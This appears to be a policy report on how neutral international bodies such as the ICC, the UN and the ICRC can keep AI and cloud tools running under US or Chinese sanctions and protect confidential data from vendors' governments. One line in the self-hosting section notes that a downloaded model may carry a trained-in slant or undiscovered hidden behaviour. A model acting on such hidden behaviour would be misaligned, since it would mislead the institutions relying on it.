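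The prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court went furthest in adopting American technology. In 2022 it began Project Harmony, an evidence platform, with Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and their joint venture Avanade. Investigators review evidence in RelativityOne, cloud software that the court gets from a Chicago company under a five-year, $2.5 million contract. They store it in eVault, which comes from a Boston company. Witnesses, states and human rights groups submit material through OTPLink, a website that uses AI to help staff process the submissions. A ban on supplying American technology to the court would therefore affect its handling of evidence as well as its email.

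### From one email account to the whole court

The sanctions began on 6 February 2025 with a White House executive order, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court*. It lets the US government freeze the assets of foreigners who directly help the court investigate or prosecute Americans, or citizens of certain allies such as Israel, without the consent of the suspect's government. Americans may not supply a sanctioned person with money, goods or services. According to Lingsma, violators risk up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, was the first person sanctioned.

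In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". But Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade* reports that Microsoft also confirmed to a Dutch website that a sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, without specifying whether this concerned only a private account. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court*, Microsoft argued that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

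These statements are compatible if the court remained a customer while one sanctioned person lost access. It is still unclear who disconnected Khan. Either way, the court's prosecutor had to change email provider because of an order that did not name the court as a target.

The court had started copying its evidence in January 2025, in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the prosecutor's use of technology, told Lingsma that the office's work slowed for the first few months because staff didn't know what might break the rules. But investigations continued, and American technology companies kept serving the court.

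By the end of 2025 the listings had grown to cover 11 officials, and on 18 August 2026 the United States added a senior trial lawyer and the court's president, Tomoko Akane (Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026)). That autumn the US government counted 17 listings. The other four appear to be Francesca Albanese, an independent expert appointed by the UN, and three Palestinian human rights groups, so the order had already reached someone doing UN work.

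On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from ZenDiS, a company that the German interior ministry set up. In May 2026 it sought suppliers of support for SUSE and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system from European companies, and for Postgres, an open-source database (ICC's *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026)).

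The International Criminal Court itself decided to stop using Microsoft's software. On 25 September 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that the court had switched to openDesk to prepare for further sanctions (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026)). The switch may have happened before September. The report mentions only general software, so it is unclear whether the evidence platform that Microsoft helped to build moved too. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan described the changes as a "buffer" against sanctions. The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking.

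The sanctions may have deterred a supplier even in the Netherlands, the court's host country. On 21 September CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had refused new contracts with the court for fear of American penalties. CNews took the report from TASS, the Russian state news agency. The court has issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, which gives Russian state media a reason to publicise the court's difficulties, so the claim deserves some caution until ProcoliX or the court confirms it. Even if the report is true, refusing new contracts is a smaller step than ending existing services.

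### What the designation of the court forbids

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its main sanctions list. The listing freezes all the court's property in the United States, or in the possession or control of Americans anywhere, and whoever holds it must report it to OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions (Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026)). American companies need a licence to do business with the court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate".

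OFAC published four general licences the same day, each a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. According to their titles in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), License 13 covers "certain transactions" with the court, 14 covers telecommunications and enterprise software, 15 covers pensions, and 16 covers detainees.

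IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes a 180-day permission for activities needed to keep the court operating. This appears to be License 13. The State Department said the period gives the court's member countries time to address American concerns. Counted from 9 October, the 180 days end on 7 April 2027. Rubio threatened further measures if talks fail.

License 14 matters more for software. Quell (2026), in *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, wrote that American technology companies had six months to wind down their business with the court. But the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later found that License 14 lets them keep supplying, developing and maintaining enterprise software for the court, with no end date. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarized the newspaper's story in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作*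 (2026). Its summary is consistent with OFAC's title and with IANS, which mentions cloud computing and software. So the six-month deadline probably does not apply to most of the court's software.

Whether License 14 covers AI services is uncertain. Neither its title nor the press accounts of it mention AI, so much depends on how OFAC interprets "enterprise software":

- A chat assistant that comes as a feature of an ordinary office suite has a good claim to be covered.
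- A model rented through a general cloud account probably has one too, if cloud computing is covered as broadly as IANS suggests.
- A contract with an AI company to build a tool for sifting war-crimes evidence is much harder to place, because it would directly support the investigations that the United States objects to.

The word "certain" in the title is another sign that the permission has limits. A court in this position should ask OFAC for a written answer before it relies on an American model, and expect some vendors to refuse even if OFAC says yes.

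Thorne predicted in March 2026 that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt", but the licences have postponed any test of that prediction. Akane said that the court would continue its work, and eight governments, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected to the sanctions. Three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying order (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). In late October the court and its officials won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize (Mr. Online's *Internationaal Strafhof wint Sacharov-prijs te midden van Amerikaanse sancties* (2026)).

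The clearest damage so far is among the court's partners. The Dutch investigative platform Investico and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court (Comiteau 2026, *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure*).

### Why a contract can't prevent a cut-off

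Sanctions law overrides a vendor's contract. A company that has agreed to provide five years of service commits a crime if it continues after the government forbids it, and no American court will order it to continue. The customer may have a claim for damages, but most vendors' standard terms exclude liability in this situation, and a customer on a sanctions list could not collect the money from an American company without a licence.

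Companies outside the United States are not bound in the same way, but they have reasons to comply anyway. The 2025 order allows the United States to list any foreign person or company that gives a listed person "financial, material, or technological support". A Dutch hosting company that ended up on the list could lose its American suppliers, its card payments and probably its bank, a risk seldom worth taking for one customer. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, lost the use of Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and Google after the United States listed him, and his French bank blocked his card, according to IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap*.

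Fear also makes companies do more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to discourage it. The suppliers' caution is understandable. In the notice announcing the court's designation, OFAC also said that Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a freight company, would pay $175,015 to settle ten apparent violations, in a case it classed as non-egregious. Pegasus had helped to import a machine from a company on a sanctions list and had taken six months to answer a subpoena fully.

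The government that imposes the sanctions also decides the exemptions. OFAC can amend or revoke a general licence at any time, and the court has no right to one. A State Department spokesperson told *de Volkskrant* that exemptions are common where they suit American economic interests and national security. License 14 protects American companies' sales as much as it protects the court, and it keeps the court's files with companies that American authorities can compel to hand over data.

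That commercial interest is also the best reason not to exaggerate the risk. The United States never joined the court and says it wants to dismantle it, yet after 20 months of mounting pressure on the court, Washington still chose to let American companies supply the software. The UN and the ICRC are in a much better position. The United States is a founding member of the UN and hosts its headquarters, and American sanctions rules routinely exempt the official business of both organisations. The United States therefore seems very unlikely to put the whole UN on a sanctions list. It is more likely to list one investigator, rapporteur or small body whose work involves American officials or their allies, and a vendor might then close more accounts than it has to.

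### The EU blocking statute

The European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute, in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. It also lets those who suffer losses from such laws sue for compensation. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage it.

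The statute covers only listed laws, so the Commission would first have to add the 2025 order. Adding the renewed sanctions on Iran in 2018 took about two months. On the day of the court's designation, the Netherlands was still discussing this step with the Commission. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called it the "nuclear option".

The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, has a discouraging record. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank Bank Melli. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason, but judges must also weigh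 how much it would lose by continuing the contract. IO+'s *Nieuwe Amerikaanse sancties ICC bedreigen Europese soevereiniteit* (2026) describes the same problem for Dutch banks, since losing access to dollars would usually cost them more than a European fine.

The statute would help even less with AI. It could bar a Dutch hosting company from dropping the court because of the sanctions, but it would be harder to use against a company that declines new business, as ProcoliX reportedly did. It also can't protect access to a model that runs on an American company's servers in the United States. The statute applies to that company's European subsidiary, but if the parent switches the model off, the subsidiary has nothing to supply.

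### When a government distrusts its own vendor

A vendor can also come into conflict with its own government. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

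In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

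The designation concerns American government purchasing and doesn't order Anthropic to stop serving anyone else. But a neutral institution could make nearly the same argument as the government. The Pentagon can write Anthropic's contracts, inspect its work and take it to court, and it still regarded the company's control over the model as a danger. A UN office that rents the same model has far less power over the vendor and also has to worry about the vendor's government.

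The case also counts in favour of American vendors. Anthropic refused a demand from its own government, sued, and won in one of the two courts, so it would be wrong to assume that an American AI company simply does what Washington wants. But the dispute was about what the government could buy. A company that defied a sanctions order would risk prosecution, and no company has publicly defied one for the ICC.

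### Cut-offs by AI companies themselves

AI companies have withdrawn models from customers because of their location or ownership. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access from China to its models through its developer service. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China and other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. Neither step was aimed at international bodies, but the UN has offices in many countries that American vendors don't serve. This is presumably why the UN Secretariat, in its 2026 survey of coding agents, asked vendors to list the places where they couldn't deliver.

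No Chinese vendor or authority appears to have cut off an international body's access to an AI model, but China has the legal means to do so. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including some for analysing text and speech, to the list of exports that need a government licence. In March 2021 its foreign ministry imposed sanctions on ten Europeans and four organisations, among them the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee, and restricted them and associated institutions from doing business with China. A neutral body that published a finding on Xinjiang could face similar sanctions. It could then lose access to an online Chinese model as quickly as to an American one, although a downloaded copy would keep running.

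### An inventory and an exit time for each dependency

Planning starts with a list of everything that would stop working if a given government ordered suppliers to cut off service. Besides the model, the list should include the company that hosts it, the software it is built into, the system staff use to log in, and the bank that handles payments. It should also record each supplier's parent company and how much business the parent does in the United States or China, since a European reseller of an American model offers little protection.

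Each entry needs an exit time, meaning how long the institution would take to move the work elsewhere, and the longest gap in service that the work can stand. Here is an invented example for a small mediation office:

| Dependency | Whose order could stop it | Exit time | Longest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant in the office suite | United States | 2 days, using another chat tool | 1 week |
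| Rented American model for translation | United States | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Search index of past agreements, built with the same vendor's model | United States | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Login system for every tool, including the fallback | United States | 3 months | 1 hour |
| Bank that pays the vendors | United States, through the bank's fear of penalties | 2 months | 1 month |

Only the chat assistant is in good shape. The login system is the most urgent problem, because if it fails, staff can't reach the replacement tools either.

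The search index is easy to overlook. Many document chatbots find relevant passages by using a model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then looking for similar lists. One vendor's embeddings don't work with another vendor's model, so changing vendors means processing the whole archive again. An institution should check whether any document chatbot it runs works this way, and keep the original texts where it can reach them without the vendor.

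Leaving a vendor tends to take longer than people expect. Just under 11 months passed between the ICC's announcement that it would adopt openDesk and the report that it had stopped using Microsoft's software. The move may have finished sooner, and a court would work faster in an emergency. But if the ICC had waited until it was itself designated, and the 180-day limit had applied to office software, it would have had about six months to complete a move that may have taken nearly 11.

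A slow switch to a replacement model also leaves a backlog. Suppose a translation office receives 40 documents a day and can finish 45 with a model but only 25 without one. If switching takes 60 working days, the office falls behind by 15 documents a day and builds up a backlog of 900. With the new model it can clear five a day, so catching up takes another 180 working days. If switching takes 10 days, the backlog is 150 and takes 30 days to clear. Each unfilled translator post further reduces the number of documents the office can finish without a model.

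### A fallback that staff have already used

A fallback should not depend on the same government as the model it replaces. Using two American models protects an institution if one company goes bankrupt, but a US sanctions order would probably stop both. For the most urgent work, the fallback may have to be a person with enough time and a phrasebook of agreed terms.

The fallback model may also have a different national slant. If an office switches models during a mediation, its summaries could suddenly cast more doubt on one party's claims, and that party would notice. The institution should therefore audit the fallback in advance, and again whenever either model changes.

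The other test is a drill. The technical staff switch off the main model without much warning, first for one ordinary day and later for a week, and record what stops working. They should also turn off the vendor's login system and use only copies of documents stored elsewhere. A drill can reveal that only one person knows the password or that the fallback can't read scanned pages. Two drills a year are probably enough for most offices, though work that can't wait a day probably needs more.

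Someone must also have the authority to switch before a cut-off happens. The ICC had 20 months between the first order and its own designation, and it used that time. An institution can agree in advance on which events will trigger the switch, such as sanctions on any staff member, a supplier refusing new work or a bank asking about payments.

### What to put in the contract

Good terms can make a cut-off slower and narrower, though no contract can prevent one.

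| Term | What it gains | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor must report any government order that affects the service | Time to switch | The order may take effect the same day, or forbid the vendor to disclose it |
| The vendor may stop only what the law requires | Other accounts keep working when one official is listed | The vendor's lawyers decide what the law requires |
| The vendor must use existing licences and apply for new ones | Less overcompliance | The government can refuse or revoke a licence |
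| The institution can export its documents, prompts and logs at any time, in a common format | A fallback can start with the full record | The right may be useless after a listing |
| The vendor must keep a fixed model version available and give notice before retiring it | Audits stay valid for longer | It doesn't survive a government order |

An institution needs to use its right to export data early. Once the United States puts an institution on its sanctions list, American companies must freeze any of its property they hold. That could arguably include files on their servers, in which case returning them might need a licence. Copying the files every week to storage that no American or Chinese company controls avoids this problem. Paying a vendor in advance does not help, because that money would be frozen too.

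An institution that hurriedly drops one country's products can also seem to take sides. It can more easily defend an exit plan that it adopted before any dispute began and that covers every foreign supplier, whether American, Chinese or European.

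## Protecting confidential material from the vendor's government

An institution notices a cut-off at once because its tools stop working, but it may never find out that a government is reading its papers through a vendor.

### What staff reveal when they use a hosted model

A hosted model needs readable text to answer a question, so its host can copy whatever staff send. Staff expose four things:

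- **Prompts.** These can be more sensitive than any document. A mediator who asks how one side would react if clause 4 disappeared has revealed the next proposal.
- **Files.** These include uploads, and anything the assistant fetches for itself from mailboxes and shared folders.
- **Logs.** Vendors often keep prompts and answers for a time to investigate faults and misuse.
- **Patterns of use.** The vendor can see who logs in, when, from where and in which languages. If three mediators based in Geneva log in from a hotel in Muscat and translate 40 pages between Arabic and Persian overnight, the records reveal the talks without a word of the text.

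The added exposure from an AI assistant depends on what its vendor already holds. The UN Development Programme had moved 22,000 staff email accounts to the cloud by 2014, according to InterPARES Trust (2017), a research project on digital records. If Microsoft already hosts an office's email, a Microsoft assistant adds prompts, answers and logs to what the company holds. An assistant from a second vendor gives another company access too.

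The UN assured staff in its Copilot guidance that their data stays in the UN's own IT environment, but Microsoft runs that environment and must obey American law.

### What American law allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 established that American warrants reach data that American companies store abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act does not define that phrase, which *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (2020) tries to clarify. To get the content of messages and files, prosecutors normally need a judge to find probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime.

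Forced disclosure is a real risk for institutions that talk to people the United States wants to prosecute. *Cloud and government access* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of a data-protection handbook for humanitarian organisations, gives the example of an organisation that negotiates access with the leader of a listed terrorist group and keeps its notes on European servers run by a New York company. American authorities could make the company hand over the notes for a case against the leader, and might forbid the company to tell the organisation.

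Foreign-intelligence law matters more to a mediator, because it doesn't require a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers. A secret court approves the procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2014 the *Washington Post* reported that the court's 2010 approval covered intelligence about international bodies such as the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

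Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The FISA court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress renews the power, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. Each order will require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and few UN officials would fit that description.

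It would be unwise to plan on the lapse, though. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the government and senior Democrats want to renew the power before the new Congress sits. In June two Republican senators suggested an executive order to fill any gap. The warrant requirement that privacy groups want would cover only searches for Americans' communications.

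The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records with a National Security Letter, without a judge's approval. These letters can't be used to get the content of messages, but the records can help show who was in touch with whom.

Companies outside the United States can also be subject to such laws. Britain has similar powers, and an agreement with the United States lets each country's authorities send orders for data to the other's providers. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules have let authorities in one member state demand data from providers in another.

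### What Chinese law allows

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is shorter and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and the law does not require a court's approval. A French parliamentary hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), treated the law and Section 702 as comparable routes to secret access.

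Chinese officials reject this reading. They point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights, and in 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. There is no public case of a Chinese AI company handing over a foreign institution's prompts, but this is only weak reassurance, since a company with a duty of secrecy could not disclose that it had done so.

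The practical risk comes from Chinese online services. According to DeepSeek's 2025 privacy policy, its service stores users' data in China. Beijing has no comparable legal way to obtain prompts that people enter into a Chinese model downloaded to their own machines.

American law has clear advantages for an ordinary customer, including court oversight, published statistics and vendors that sometimes sue the government. These advantages matter less to a neutral institution. If a mediator's notes on an incident in the Taiwan Strait reached Washington, Beijing would care little that a judge had approved the procedure.

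### What the UN's immunity is worth

On paper, the UN has strong protection. The *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of the UN*, adopted in 1946, makes the UN's property and assets immune from search and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and its archives inviolable wherever they are. The United States joined the convention in 1970 and China in 1979. In 2010 an American federal appeals court held that the convention applies directly in American courts. A warrant for the UN's files on a Microsoft server should therefore fail if somebody raises the immunity.

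The difficulty is getting somebody to invoke the institution's legal immunity. If a government asks the UN for a document, UN lawyers refuse, but if it asks the vendor, the request goes to the vendor's lawyers, who may not know that the account belongs to a body with immunity. Marelli points out that the institution may have no standing to object and, under a secrecy order, may not know about the request.

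The CLOUD Act's special procedure for challenges doesn't cover the UN either. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a provider can use it when disclosure would break the law of a foreign government that has a qualifying agreement with the United States. The UN is not a government and has no such agreement. A vendor could still cite the convention under ordinary law, but only if it chose to.

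Under the convention, disputes between the UN and a member state also go to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides accept as decisive. China has a reservation to that clause. The United States does not, but the UN can't dispute an order it doesn't know about.

Other institutions have less protection. Immunities bind only the states that have granted them, and the United States and China have not joined the agreement that protects the ICC's archives. InterPARES Trust's *Extraterritoriality* found that some founding documents make archives inviolable "wherever located" while others omit those words, which could matter when the archive is on a vendor's servers.

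The convention protects documents that the UN owns or holds, but a vendor could argue that its usage logs are its own business records. An easy fix is for the contract to state that prompts, answers and logs all belong to the institution.

### Crypto AG and the African Union

Crypto AG, a company in Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, based on internal intelligence histories, that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought it in 1970. The company sold many customers machines whose codes the two agencies could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until the company's sale in 2018. The *Post*'s list of customers included the UN.

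The company had denied such claims for decades. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, who apparently knew nothing, and held him for nine months. The CIA and BND declined to comment on the 2020 reports, but officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The firms that bought parts of the business denied any link to intelligence services. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that foreign agencies had owned the company and found that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known this since 1993.

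Crypto AG's customers could not tell from its Swiss address who owned the company or what was in its machines. The same is true of a "neutral" AI host today, so an institution should ask who ultimately owns the host, whose software it runs and who can change that software. Keeping the machines on their own premises did not protect Crypto AG's customers, because they sent the weakly encrypted messages over lines that others could tap.

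The African Union case is much less certain. China paid for the Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state company built it. The building opened in 2012. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported, citing unnamed sources, that technicians had noticed a year earlier that the building's servers were busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. They concluded that the servers had been copying their contents to Shanghai every night for five years. The Union reportedly bought new servers, encrypted its communications and found hidden microphones.

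China's ambassador to the Union called the report "ridiculous and preposterous". Moussa Faki Mahamat, who headed the Union's commission, said the allegations were false. The *Financial Times* reported that other officials had confirmed the story, but nobody has published a forensic report. It is reasonable to think the copying probably happened, but it isn't as well established as the ownership of Crypto AG.

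If *Le Monde* was right, owning the servers gave no protection because someone else had set them up, and a simple check of outgoing traffic could have exposed the copying years earlier.

### Five protective measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | Stored files and chats | Text while the model works on it | Patterns of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract promises | Exposed to a valid order | Exposed | Exposed |
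| Regional hosting by the same vendor | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Customer-held keys | Unreadable to the vendor | Exposed | Exposed |
| Confidential computing, with customer-held keys | Unreadable to the vendor | Protected unless the hardware or its software fails | Mostly exposed |
| Self-hosting | Exposed only to intruders and insiders | The same | The same |

**Contract promises** bind the vendor but not its government. Useful ones commit the vendor to refer government requests for data to the institution, contest them in court, and tell the authorities that immunities may apply. Marelli suggests the last of these, which the vendor can do even when it is barred from telling the institution about a request.

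The most valuable promise a vendor can make is to keep less data. If 200 staff each send 20 prompts per working day, a vendor that keeps logs for a month of 22 working days would hold 88,000 prompts that a single order could reach. A vendor that keeps logs for a year would hold about a million, and one that keeps none could hand over only what staff typed after the order arrived. Courts can also override such promises. In May 2025 a New York court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, although the order exempted business customers with a no-retention agreement.

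Vendors say they very rarely disclose customer data to governments. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records testimony that Microsoft, Google and Amazon gave under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. Corine de Bilbao of Microsoft France said the company had never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Amazon's Arnaud David said it had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, even in response to secret requests. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said American law allowed the number of intelligence requests to be reported only in vague ranges, such as 0 to 500.

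The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, asked how the others could give exact counts of secret requests. The rapporteur asked whether they would have to obey an American judge's final order. Google said it complies with judges, and the other two did not answer yes or no. The testimony is good evidence that criminal warrants rarely reach government customers, but much weaker evidence about intelligence collection.

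**Regional hosting** in a European data centre still leaves data within reach of the CLOUD Act if an American company owns the centre, because the act applies to data the company controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's legal director, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities (heise's *Not sovereign*).

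A stronger version puts a separate local company in control. S3NS, a French cloud service controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's technology, but Google has only a non-voting observer's seat. That removes most of the American legal risk. But the French state is Thales's largest shareholder, so a party to a dispute involving France would have the same objection about the French government.

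**Customer-held keys** make stored files unreadable to the vendor. The institution encrypts the files and keeps the keys in its own vault, so a vendor that receives an order can hand over only scrambled text. The CLOUD Act doesn't oblige providers to decrypt. Keys managed by the vendor don't give this protection. However, an AI model can't summarise scrambled text, so the file has to be decrypted while the model works, and the vendor could copy it then.

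**Confidential computing** is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the machine's operator can't open. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply data protected in this way when the customer holds the keys.

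The customer still has to trust the chip, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's sealed areas. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a hosting company has. Confidential computing is worth having because it makes secret access much harder and more expensive, but it isn't enough to protect a witness's name.

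Self-hosting means the institution runs the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send its data to the vendor. A government that wants the data must then either ask the institution, which can refuse and invoke its immunity, or break in. The model's parameters can't send anything anywhere, but the software around them can, through updates, error reports or web searches. The machines that handle the most sensitive files should therefore have no outside connection. On other machines, staff should log outgoing traffic and check what is sent at night.

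### How the Red Cross protects its data

The ICRC relies on confidentiality more than almost any other institution, because governments let it visit prisoners on the understanding that it won't publish what it sees. Its 1993 agreement with Switzerland makes its archives inviolable wherever they are. The United States granted it privileges in 1988 under a general law on international organisations. The ICRC also has its own data-protection rules, an independent commission that oversees them, and a delegation in Luxembourg that works on secure infrastructure.

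None of this prevented a serious breach. On 18 January 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, detainees and families separated by war. They had entered on 9 November, 70 days earlier, through a login program that the ICRC had not updated. The servers were in Switzerland, and the breach did not involve a government order to a vendor. Large cloud companies usually install such updates faster than a humanitarian organisation can, which is the best argument for using them. An institution that moves a model to its own machines to escape foreign surveillance has to maintain those machines as well as a cloud company would.

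The ICRC also limits how much data could be stolen from it. Under its 2019 biometrics policy, people who give a fingerprint to receive aid keep the data on a card, and the ICRC does not store it centrally. In the same year, states and Red Cross societies adopted a resolution urging that nobody request or use family-reunification data for purposes incompatible with humanitarian work. The resolution isn't binding, but the ICRC can cite it when a government asks for such data.

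The ICRC appears not to have published which language models its delegates may use, but the principle behind the card works with any model. Before giving a text to a model, staff can replace names, places and dates with codes and keep the key on paper or on a separate machine. The model can summarise an interview with "Witness 14" just as well as one with a named person. Codes don't protect someone whose story identifies them, such as the only doctor in a besieged town, so that interview should stay on a machine with no outside connection.

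## Running open-weight models on the institution's own machines

A machine with no outside connection can only run a model stored on it, so the institution needs an open-weight one. Self-hosting removes most of the risk of losing access or having data exposed through the vendor. It also keeps the model the same until staff replace it, so an audit from March still describes the model they use in September.

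A downloaded model still carries any slant its developer trained into it and any hidden behaviour that nobody has found. Its knowledge also goes out of date. According to an interview published by the Swiss IT firm ti&m, the makers of the Swiss model Apertus were still working with data that ended in spring 2024. Without newer documents to consult, a model trained on such data could name Bashar al-Assad as president of Syria, although he was overthrown in December 2024.

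Self-hosting also does little to make an institution look neutral. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, largely over fears about data. An offline copy sends no data to China, but governments could still object to its origin.

### Whether a government can reach a downloaded copy

Export controls and sanctions act on people and companies, so they can't delete a model already stored on an institution's machines. American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models but left out open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it" that summer. A ban would mainly have affected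 future releases.

Sanctions are a bigger problem because they bind Americans wherever they work. If the United States sanctioned a court that runs an American model on its own servers, the model would keep working, but Hugging Face, the American company whose site hosts most open weights, would probably have to refuse the court further downloads. An American engineer on the court's staff might need a licence to keep maintaining the system. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but no court seems to have decided whether a model's weights qualify.

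Sanctions threaten the hardware more than the model. Nearly all the chips that run large models come from Nvidia and AMD, both American. If the United States sanctioned the institution, a server it already owns would keep running, but spare parts, repairs and software updates could stop. Buying Huawei chips would make the institution dependent on China instead. Buying a spare server in advance is the simplest protection.

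China could also stop its companies from publishing new models, and any developer could decide that giving models away is no longer profitable. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open models, is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't grant rights to companies based mainly in the European Union, and a body in The Hague should ask a lawyer whether this exclusion applies to it. Before any dispute begins, staff should store the weights, the licence and the software that runs the model on machines they control.

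### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that merges several tests. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index.

| Best open-weight model | Score | First closed model to match it | Days behind |
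|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The Chinese model, Kimi, is therefore about three months behind, and the American one is about six. The gap widens between releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

Most other estimates are larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which it compares to the gap in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *What comes next with open models*, on the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives a range of 6 to 18 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models on material resembling the public tests. An institution's own work is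 more like a private test, so three months may be optimistic.

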